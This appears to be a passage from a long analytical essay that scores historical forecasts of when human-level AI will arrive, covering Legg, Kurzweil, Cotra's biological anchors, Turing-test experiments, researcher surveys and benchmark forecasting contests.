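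Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, objected in the comments that the 90% interval was too narrow. He argued that anyone this confident needs to explain why equally capable people who give very different dates are wrong. He cited Joshua Tenenbaum, who later co-wrote *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, as an example. Legg answered that very few people followed both neuroscience and AGI, and that those he had asked roughly agreed with him, though he admitted they were probably a biased sample. He also expected little from cognitive science, Tenenbaum's field. This doesn't really answer Shulman, because Legg was counting only the opinions of people who shared his approach.

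### What the curve allows

On the last day of 2011, Legg repeated the mode of 2025 and the mean of 2028 and added that his forecast was log-normal. This means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The waiting time itself then has a long tail on the late side, which makes the mean later than the mode. If *m* is the median wait and *s* is the spread of the bell curve,

mode = *m* exp(−*s*²) and mean = *m* exp(*s*²/2).

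His mode is 15 years after the end of 2009, and his mean is 18 years after it. Dividing the mean by the mode gives exp(1.5*s*²) = 18/15 = 1.2, so *s* is about 0.35. The median wait is then 16.9 years, so the median date is almost exactly the start of 2027. About two-thirds of the probability lies between 2022 and 2034.

This curve gave AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, so the absence of AGI so far doesn't refute it, even though the famous year 2025 has passed. Given that AGI hasn't arrived, the curve now implies about a 46% chance that it will by the end of 2030. There would be strong evidence against the curve only if AGI still hadn't arrived by about 2040, an outcome to which it gave about a 4% chance.

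Legg gave quite different figures in an interview the same year. Asked when human-level machine intelligence would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, assuming no global catastrophe, he answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. From 2011, those are waits of 7, 17 and 39 years. Each is a little over twice the one before, so they also fit a log-normal curve quite well. On a bell curve, the 10% and 90% points lie 1.28 spreads from the middle, so

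*s* ≈ ln(17/7)/1.28 ≈ 0.69 and *s* ≈ ln(39/17)/1.28 ≈ 0.65.

This forecast's spread is nearly twice that of the other, which reaches 90% in about 2036 rather than about 2050. Legg seems not to have noticed the difference. People often give inconsistent answers when they describe their uncertainty in two ways, and the wider figures answer Shulman's objection better. The two curves will be hard to tell apart until the 2030s, because both give roughly even odds of AGI by now. Legg has hardly changed his forecast since then, and gives even odds of minimal AGI by 2028.

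The interviewer also asked Legg what milestone would mean human-level AI was within five years. Legg said we would be getting close when a machine could learn a wide range of games from raw input and transfer its understanding between them. DeepMind's Atari programs learned a wide range of games from raw input but did not transfer their understanding between them, which agents have only recently begun to do.

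### Gato, the proto-AGI

Legg's December 2011 post also contained a prediction that is easier to check. He expected that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI" with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned instead of programmed. It would also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

By the end of 2019, researchers had separate systems that could do each of these things, but no single system that could do them all. DeepMind, Legg's company, came close in May 2022 with Gato, a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters. It used the same parameters for all 604 of its tasks, which included playing Atari games, captioning pictures, chatting and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind converted words, image patches, button presses and the movements of a robot's joints into the same kind of token sequence, and trained the network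 to predict the next action or word from the tokens before it.

Gato fell short of what Legg had described. It had no hearing, its conversation was often shallow or wrong, and it usually needed extra training for a new task. It learned mostly by copying recordings of specialist programs that had already mastered each task, and on about 450 of the tasks it reached at least half of the specialist's score. It was a partial success, two and a half years late. Somebody could probably have built something similar in 2019 by combining existing methods, but few people were trying. Later models filled most of the gaps. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o could take in text, sound and pictures, and Gemini Robotics added movement a year later.

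### Kurzweil's 2029

Kurzweil's date depends more on hardware than Legg's does. Yudkowsky reports that in 2001 Kurzweil estimated that the brain does 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. Kurzweil expected the same money to buy ten billion times as much computing power by 2049, which would require computing power per dollar to double about every nine months.

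Actual progress was slower. In 2023, a graphics card costing a little over $1,000 did about 5 × 10¹³ ordinary operations per second, or perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ at the low precision that neural networks tolerate. Kurzweil's prediction was therefore roughly 50 to 400 times too high. This error matters less to his date for AI than its size suggests, because companies now train and run their models in data centres that cost billions of dollars.

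In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil gave 2029 as the date for human-level AI. According to AI Impacts, he based this mostly on extrapolating hardware progress, together with a belief that the understanding needed for the software was also growing exponentially. He expected much of that understanding to come from studying the brain. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen objected in 2011 that brain science was moving much too slowly. Allen seems to have been right about brain science, but language models didn't require anyone to understand the brain.

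At a talk in about 2004, Yudkowsky raised another problem with Kurzweil's graph. He asked why computing power would keep growing at the same pace until 2059 if machines matched people in the 2020s and then became thousands of times faster. Kurzweil answered that research by machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this treated the graph as the cause of progress, when the trend came from human engineers thinking at human speed.

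In 2002, Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The loser will give $20,000 to a charity of the winner's choice. Kapor thought that questioning would expose a machine because it lacked a body and a human life. According to AI Impacts, Kapor's explanation is so vague about timing that it's unclear whether he expects human-level AI at all.

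Under the rules, Kurzweil needs a machine that can pass as human for hours with judges who are trying to expose it. Three judges each spend two hours talking by text with each of four candidates, three people and the computer. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as those of two of the three people.

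### The Turing-test experiments

The best-known experiment on recent models was much shorter. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, published it in March 2025. Their 284 participants, some students and the others recruited online, played 1,023 games. In each game, a judge had five minutes to exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. A judge guessing at random would mistake the machine for the person half the time.

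| Machine | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.5, told to act as a particular kind of person | 73% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same instructions | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, with only basic instructions | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, with only basic instructions | 36% |
| ELIZA, a program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, with only basic instructions | 21% |

The model had instructions to play a rather introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With this persona, GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the actual people did. Without it, the model did worse than chance, so much of its success came from instructions people had written.

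Turing predicted that by about 2000, the average judge would be wrong at least 30% of the time after five minutes. GPT-4.5 easily passed that mark, about 25 years late. But five minutes is not a very demanding test. A typical conversation had only about eight messages, and judges were wrong 23% of the time even about ELIZA, which mainly turns their own words into questions.

Sharon Temtsin and colleagues at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand got nearly the opposite result in an experiment also published in 2025. They followed Turing's instructions more closely and set no time limit, and all but one of their participants correctly identified the machine. But they used GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, so it's impossible to say how much of the difference came from the extra time and how much from the weaker model.

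Neither experiment settles the bet. If three judges each independently had a 73% chance of being fooled, at least two would be fooled about 82% of the time (0.73³ + 3 × 0.73² × 0.27). That would probably satisfy the bet's first condition, but there is no reason to think a success rate from five minutes would hold for two hours. In two hours, the judges could teach the candidate a new game, for example, or return to something it had said an hour earlier. No machine is known to have passed under the bet's rules by the end of 2026. A pass would be only indirect evidence of human-level competence, since a machine could imitate a person well and still be unable to do most people's jobs.

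### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computation needed to run a mind. By 2020 it was clear that training modern systems also takes an enormous amount of computation. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

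Her model looks for the first year in which

spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency ≥ requirement.

Spending is what a developer would pay for its largest training run. The requirement is the number of FLOP needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. Algorithmic efficiency starts at 1 in 2020 and rises as researchers find ways to get the same result with less computation.

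Nobody knew how much computing power was required, so Cotra took six guesses, called "anchors", from biology. According to a summary by the research institute Epoch AI, one anchor is all the computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. Another is the computation a human brain does between birth and the age of 32, which is roughly 10²⁴ FLOP (10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about a billion seconds). Cotra scaled this figure up because machines generally learn less efficiently than brains.

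| Anchor | What it assumes | Median requirement in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes as much computation as growing up, scaled up for inefficiency | About 10²⁷ |
| Neural network (three versions) | The model has somewhat more computing power than a brain and learns like the networks of 2020 | About 10³¹ to 10³⁸ |
| Genome | The model has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | About 10³³ |
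| Evolution | Training repeats all the brain activity in our evolutionary history | More than 10⁴⁰ |

The figures for the lifetime and the genome come from *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, Cotra gave the three neural-network anchors 65% of the total weight. She gave another 10% to the possibility that all six anchors were far too low.

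The neural-network versions use the formula

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *N*.

Here *F* is the computation the model does for each second of thinking. Cotra used about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain. *N* is the number of practice examples, which grows with the number of parameters. For a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses, *N* is about 2 × 10¹³. *H* is the effective horizon, which is how long the model must act before its trainers can tell whether a change improved it. Feedback comes after every word for a model that predicts text, but might take years for one that runs a company.

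A horizon of 32 seconds requires 10¹⁶ × 32 × 2 × 10¹³, or about 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. A horizon of a year requires about a million times as much. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from a second to several years was plausible.

Cotra expected short horizons to be enough for much useful work, such as customer service, research assistance and routine coding. Her recipe for automating customer service, which ends with reinforcement learning based on people's ratings, is nearly the one OpenAI used for ChatGPT two years later. Her advisers included Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had helped develop this use of human ratings, so she was well placed to know about it. Still, her report described the method more accurately than any 2010s roadmap had.

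Cotra assumed that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so a training run of 10³¹ FLOP would have cost $100 trillion. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. If both halve every 2.5 years, each falls by a factor of 2⁸ = 256 in twenty years, and the training run would cost about $1.5 billion in 2040. If it needed a thousand times more computation, it would cost about $1.5 trillion in 2040 and about $6 billion in 2050.

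Cotra (2022) recalls in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* that combining all the anchors gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky, who founded the organisation now called MIRI, had once used this method himself to arrive at the date of 2021. By the time of his 2021 essay, he thought no improvement could make the method work. The essay presents his case as an invented dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others.

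According to Yudkowsky, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to plot. A biological anchor replaces the third with the amount of computation that evolution or a brain used, but he argues that machines will use computation very differently. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, he points out, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers could supply 20 watts to a computer.

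Yudkowsky also noticed that 2050 was thirty years away. The writer Charles Platt had observed decades earlier that forecasts of strong AI always seem to be thirty years out. Yudkowsky suspected that a model with enough adjustable numbers tends to produce whatever date sounds reasonable.

His strongest objection was to the estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed only every two or three years. If that were right, the methods of 2006 should be able to match the results of 2021 with about fifty times as much computation. He thought this was absurd, because researchers in 2006 could hardly train networks with more than a few layers, and a larger computer would not have changed that.

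Computing power has driven much of the progress in AI. Shulman wrote in the comments that forecasters should pay most attention to it because it had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. That is a good reason to track computing power, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how much AGI requires.

Yudkowsky's own predictions had mixed results. He suspected that simply scaling up the GPT design would stall "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". Models have gone far beyond that level, although developers have also added reinforcement learning and other changes. He was right that people would find more efficient ways to use computation. He mentioned one, the mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token, but he did not expect it to succeed. DeepSeek's R1 and many other leading models now use it.

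### The 2022 revision

In 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI ten years earlier, to about 2040. She now gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had previously given it 15% by 2036, so her odds for that date had roughly tripled. Her median had gone from thirty years away to eighteen in two years, which also broke Platt's pattern.

Cotra changed her forecast partly because she lowered the bar for what a transformative model must do. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does. She now thought a model that could automate most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems would soon automate the rest. She had also come to think that the first transformative models would not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made short horizons more plausible. She also corrected her estimate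 of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which had been nearly ten times too low. Finally, progress in deep learning had not stalled, and on some benchmarks it had beaten forecasters' expectations.

*Two year update on my personal AI timelines* left Cotra's most important error, her estimate of how fast algorithms improve, largely uncorrected. Readers asked in the comments whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 2.5 years. The study she had relied on found a doubling every 16 months, and one reader had heard that newer data suggested about a year.

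### Which input was wrong

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post-mortem on the blog Astral Codex Ten, traces most of the error to this assumption. Its figures come from Epoch AI via John Crox, who in 2025 checked Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computation, meaning real computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7.

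They predicted spending and the price of computation quite well, though they ignored that companies would also make training runs longer. But they expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. On a logarithmic scale, that error accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7.

In the earlier example, if efficiency triples every year and Cotra's other assumptions hold, the training run that cost $100 trillion in 2020 costs about $1.7 billion in 2028. With her own figure for efficiency, the cost would not fall that far until about 2040.

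Cotra had said that she had done very little research on this input. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because nobody can optimise directly for a task that no machine has yet done. Using the measured rate unchanged would have closed only about a quarter of the gap.

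A more serious problem was that AlexNet's level had become easy to reach. Christiano described a similar effect in chess, in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the computation the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold. Hardware therefore mattered more for reaching the 1995 level. But the old programs could hardly have reached the 2015 level on any computer, so software mattered far more for that. Forecasts of transformative AI concern a level that no system has reached, so the gains from better algorithms are likely to be larger than an old benchmark suggests.

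Cotra's choice of anchors mattered less than her critics expected. According to the post-mortem, the highest and lowest anchors largely cancel out, and keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the result. A more serious flaw was that she used single values for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this made the model overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to the early dates many forecasters now expect. Letting the algorithmic rate vary between 30% and 200% would have given those dates much more weight.

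When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the model gave 2030. The post-mortem takes the match with current opinion as a good sign for the method, but current opinion is also a forecast, so the agreement can't show that either is right. Crox checked only how fast computation and algorithms had improved. Nobody can check how much computation transformative AI needs until someone builds it, and Yudkowsky objected most to that estimate.

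The requirement itself may soon be tested. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. If effective computation keeps growing by a factor of 10.7 a year, the largest training run will pass 10³¹ in 2027 and 10³³, the median for the genome anchor, in late 2029. If transformative AI has not arrived well into the 2030s, the lower anchors will look much too low. If it arrives before then, the biological estimates will have been either close enough to be useful or too high.

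## What surveys of AI researchers predicted

Surveys ask many researchers directly when they expect human-level machines, rather than deriving a date from a model built on several guesses about computing power, as Cotra did. They also reach people who would never publish a forecast, so they should be less one-sided than a collection of famous predictions. But the answers depend heavily on who replies and how the question is worded.

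### Ninety-five published predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI that two other researchers had gathered from literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI of roughly human ability. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. The dates varied widely, and experts were often fifty years apart.

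The paper tested two popular explanations for such dates. The first is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the dates fell within five years of it, so this explanation failed. The second is that people always predict AI 15 to 25 years ahead, which is near enough to make the work seem important and far enough to protect the forecaster's career. This explanation did better, since 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

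Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts' predictions were no different from the amateurs'. They had too few predictions to support this firmly. The difference between 34% and 39% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, so they could have missed a large real difference. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, also reported that a spreadsheet error had made the paper's graphs for the two groups look more alike than they should have.

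The paper's psychological argument holds up better. Experts tend to judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right, but nobody gets that kind of feedback on dates for AGI. Experts and the public do now differ, at least on shorter-range questions. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a continuing study, the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts.

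### Two early surveys

Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference for AGI researchers (Baum 2010, *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*). Of the 21 participants, 17 were doing AI research. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, their median dates for a machine passing the Turing test were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The organisers told participants who asked to assume an hour-long conversation, so GPT-4.5's success in five-minute games doesn't establish that a machine has passed the test as they described it.

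Participants also gave dates for a machine that could pass an online third-grade test, one that could do Nobel-quality science, and one with superhuman ability. They agreed on little about the order, except that superhuman ability would not come before the others. A strong majority thought that "integrative designs", which combine several methods as OpenCog did, were more likely to be critical to human-level AGI than narrower techniques. The main progress since then has come from language models instead.

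The survey also asked what would happen if AGI research received another $100 billion, or $1 billion on some questionnaires because of a typing error. The participants moved their dates by only a few years. That fits badly with Goertzel's later explanation that his own early predictions failed because hardly anyone was trying. But the survey covered only 21 people, who were probably unusually optimistic about AGI because they had chosen to attend a conference about it.

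Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed a wider range of people in 2012 and 2013 and published the results in 2014, in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They defined HLMI as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person, and told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Muehlhauser's figures for the hundred most-cited AI scientists came from this survey.

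| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Attendees of AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI society | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The hundred most-cited AI scientists | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

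The AGI conferences supplied 42% of the replies behind the overall median of 2040, which people often quote as the view of "AI experts". Their attendees were the most likely to answer and gave the earliest 50% date, while two of the other three groups gave 2050. Twenty-eight people answered that HLMI would never become 90% likely, and Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the medians. Counting them as later than any date would have made the median 90% date later than 2075.

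### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, to try to avoid choosing experts by reputation or by interest in AGI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the answers of the 352 people who replied, about 21% of those contacted. AI Impacts has repeated the survey three times with almost identical questions.

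Its definition of HLMI is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's. HLMI exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to ignore cases where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to judge whether machines could do the work, even if no one would adopt them.

| When AI Impacts asked | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | Years ahead | 50% chance that machines can do all occupations |
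|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | About 38 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The HLMI date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey conducted in late 2019, months before OpenAI described GPT-3, also arrived at 2060. It resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents and found that their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for this to mean much.

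*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes a later survey in which the date was about 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. AI Impacts had also widened its invitations from two publication venues to six, so the two groups weren't strictly comparable. Respondents' answers on existential risk stayed similar, which makes it less likely that the wider pool caused most of the shift in dates.

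AI Impacts published the results of the December 2024 survey in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The predicted wait had fallen from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18, whereas it would have fallen only to about 37 if researchers had kept to the date they gave in 2016. The answers predate DeepSeek's paper on R1 and most of the agents that companies now sell.

The surveys are poor evidence for the cluster of predictions 15 to 25 years ahead that Armstrong and Sotala reported. The typical respondent expected to wait about 31 years in the AGI-09 survey, about 27 in Müller and Bostrom's, and about 45 in the 2016 survey. Only the last two surveys in the series fall between 15 and 25 years. The HLMI date moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, whereas the median in Muehlhauser's chart of published predictions moved later. Researchers do seem to revise their forecasts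 when the technology changes, though not necessarily by the right amount.

### What the combined date means

The dates in the AI Impacts series are not quite the middle researcher's answer. Each respondent gives three points, for example the years by which HLMI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the analysts fit a smooth curve to them. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that researcher *i* gives to HLMI by year *t*, the combined probability is the average

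*F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *F*ᵢ(*t*),

where *n* is the number of researchers. The headline date is the year when *F*(*t*) reaches 50%. Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 90%, 30% and 30% chance of existing by 2042. The average is 50%, so 2042 becomes the headline, although two of the three think HLMI will probably not exist by then.

Other ways of combining answers can give very different dates. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median of the 50% dates was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because a few people named years in the distant future. A small change to the question can also shift the dates. AI Impacts asks some people for the years that match given probabilities and others for the probability by given years. The second version usually produces later dates.

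### Every task or every occupation

The largest discrepancy comes from asking some respondents about occupations instead of HLMI. They are asked when machines will be able to do every human occupation better and more cheaply than people. In December 2024 their combined date was 2098, compared with 2042 for HLMI.

The order makes no sense if people take the definitions literally. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. For any year,

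P(machines can do all tasks) ≤ P(machines can do all occupations).

The automation of all occupations should therefore come first or at the same time. But researchers predicted that it would come 56 years later in the latest survey, 69 years later in 2023 and more than a century later in 2022. AI Impacts has found a very large gap every time. Differences between the groups of researchers who answered each version of the question can't explain the gap either, because AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the versions are assigned at random.

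Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may account for part of it. One likely cause is that, before estimating a date for all occupations, respondents consider several particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then name a job they expect to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a difficult job probably leads them to give a later date. No such questions precede the HLMI question, and "every task" may make respondents think of the short, well-defined tasks on which researchers test their systems.

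If so, the occupation question may get the more considered answer. It could also exaggerate the difficulty by focusing attention on one job that is hard to automate. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two sets of answers for this reason, and finds that the HLMI dates have received far more coverage. Anyone who quotes 2042 as the researchers' forecast is using the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question. The surveys are more reliable on the direction of change, because both dates have moved earlier since 2022, HLMI by about 18 years and all occupations by 66.

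### The people who didn't reply

AI Impacts sent invitations for its latest survey to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, compared with 15% in 2023. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 replies remained. If the people who didn't reply hold different views, the results of either survey could be badly off.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey might have been biased towards alarm. The criticism mainly concerned the survey's most quoted result, a median 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similar. The survey's FAQ answers this well. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had thought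 little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else.

For the dates, the biases AI Impacts has been able to measure seem modest, and they tend to make the combined date too late. People who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to take part in 2023, and they expected HLMI earlier. In 2016, Asian respondents expected HLMI in 30 years and North Americans in 74, while seniority and number of citations made little difference. Employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts collects names. These employees may know more about what is coming, but they also have a financial interest in it.

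### Scoring the 2016 task list

The HLMI forecasts are not yet much of a test of the researchers' judgement, because in 2016 they gave HLMI only a 10% chance of arriving within nine years. Their forecasts for smaller achievements are more useful. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 tasks, and the forecasts below are the dates by which the researchers gave each task a 50% chance of being achieved.

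Many of the tasks are difficult to judge. One requires explanations of a computer's game moves that feel "complete" to a layman, and another requires telephone banking that annoys customers no more than a human operator does. The outcome is fairly clear for twelve tasks. "On time" means within a year of the forecast.

| Task | Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of *Angry Birds* | 2019 | People kept winning the annual contest after 2019 | Late |
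| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 | On time |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2022 | Robots have folded laundry, but slowly | Late |
| Beat the best *StarCraft II* players half the time, from video | 2022 | AlphaStar came close in 2019 | Late |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a typical person | 2024 | About 2023 | On time |
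| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | About 2023, for widely used languages | On time |
| Write simple algorithms in readable Python | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex, 2021 | Early |
| Assemble any Lego set from its instructions | 2024 | No robot has shown this | Late |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Agent57, 2020 | Early |
| Read a text aloud like a voice actor | 2025 | By 2025 | On time |
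| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | GPT-4, 2023 | Early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2, 2025 | Early |

AI achieved four tasks earlier than predicted, four on time and four late. Some of these verdicts are debatable. Pluribus never entered the World Series of Poker, but it won money from professionals in six-player games of the same form of poker. AlphaStar, DeepMind's *StarCraft* program, ranked above 99.8% of active players, but it lost to some of the very best and received information about the game directly instead of working only from the screen image.

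A calibration check has to exclude the Putnam forecast, because tasks with dates far in the future can enter the table only by succeeding early. That leaves eleven tasks with forecast dates up to 2026. If the dates were well calibrated, machines should have managed about half of them in time, and they managed seven. The count would be six under a stricter standard for poker, or eight under a more generous one for *StarCraft*. Even if the tasks were independent, well-calibrated dates would produce seven or more successes about 27% of the time, so this result is not evidence of systematic pessimism. The tasks aren't independent, since one advance in language models led to several of the successes at once, so the sample can reveal only very large errors.

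The researchers did much worse at predicting which tasks would be easy. They expected machines to manage laundry before translation, and four years before history essays. They also expected a machine to assemble Lego about 25 years before one could compete with the best young mathematicians. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, while the best human entrant scored 90. It used a great deal of computation and didn't take part in the contest, but those differences matter little against an error of 25 years. The Knoxville workshop had got the order wrong in much the same way. The two games that came later than predicted did so simply because few people kept working on them.

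Some of the predicted dates have not yet passed. Researchers expected a machine to write and perform a song good enough for the American top 40 by 2027. By late 2025, songs with machine-generated vocals had topped a specialised chart for country downloads, which takes far fewer sales than the top 40. Researchers also expected machines to be able to drive a truck by 2027, do shop work by 2031 and perform surgery by 2053.

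In 2016, surveyed researchers expected AI to write a bestselling book by 2049. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected it before 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. A change that large in seven years suggests that the original forecast had little basis. The 2023 respondents also gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, and the same odds that it could download and retrain a language model on its own, according to the abstract of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Coding agents can now do simple versions of both.

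### Are current methods enough?

Other surveys have asked about the route to AGI. In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society for AI researchers, published the views of 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This view doesn't imply a date, because a new approach could arrive next year or in fifty years. It will also be hard to judge whether they were right, because developers keep adding new kinds of training and new tools to their language models. If such a system reached AGI, people could disagree about whether it counted as scaling up an approach from 2025.

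In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, peer-reviewed or not, whether current methods are enough to reach AGI and when it will arrive. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results. Of those surveyed, 52.4% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. On timing, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% said it could arrive within two years, and 19.4% said it would take three to five. The median answer is therefore about 2029.

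That is 13 years earlier than the latest AI Impacts date for HLMI, but the two polls used different definitions. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. The system doesn't have to do physical work or be able to do everything. Because only 103 people answered, the share who expect AGI within two years or think it is already here could be off by about ten percentage points by chance alone, and differences between those who chose to answer and those who didn't could add to the error. In the spring of 2026, the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave a median date of 2050 under a much more demanding definition, assuming that AGI arrives this century.

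## Forecasts of specific capabilities, scored

Forecasts of the best score on a named benchmark by a named day are less open to dispute than forecasts about most of the tasks on the 2016 list. Forecasters have made many of these benchmark forecasts since 2021, and enough of the dates have now passed to compare one group of forecasters with another.

### A contest on four benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, opened a contest to predict the best score by any AI system on each of four benchmarks, on 30 June of each of the next four years. His research group had created two of them: MATH, a set of open-answer problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from high-school to professional level. The other two tested whether programs could recognise actions in videos and classify pictures altered to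 fool them. The contestants came from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. They gave a probability distribution over possible scores as well as a best guess, and each question had a $5,000 prize pool.

The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported an actual score of 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecast distributions. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than forecast, but resistance to altered pictures improved more slowly than forecast.

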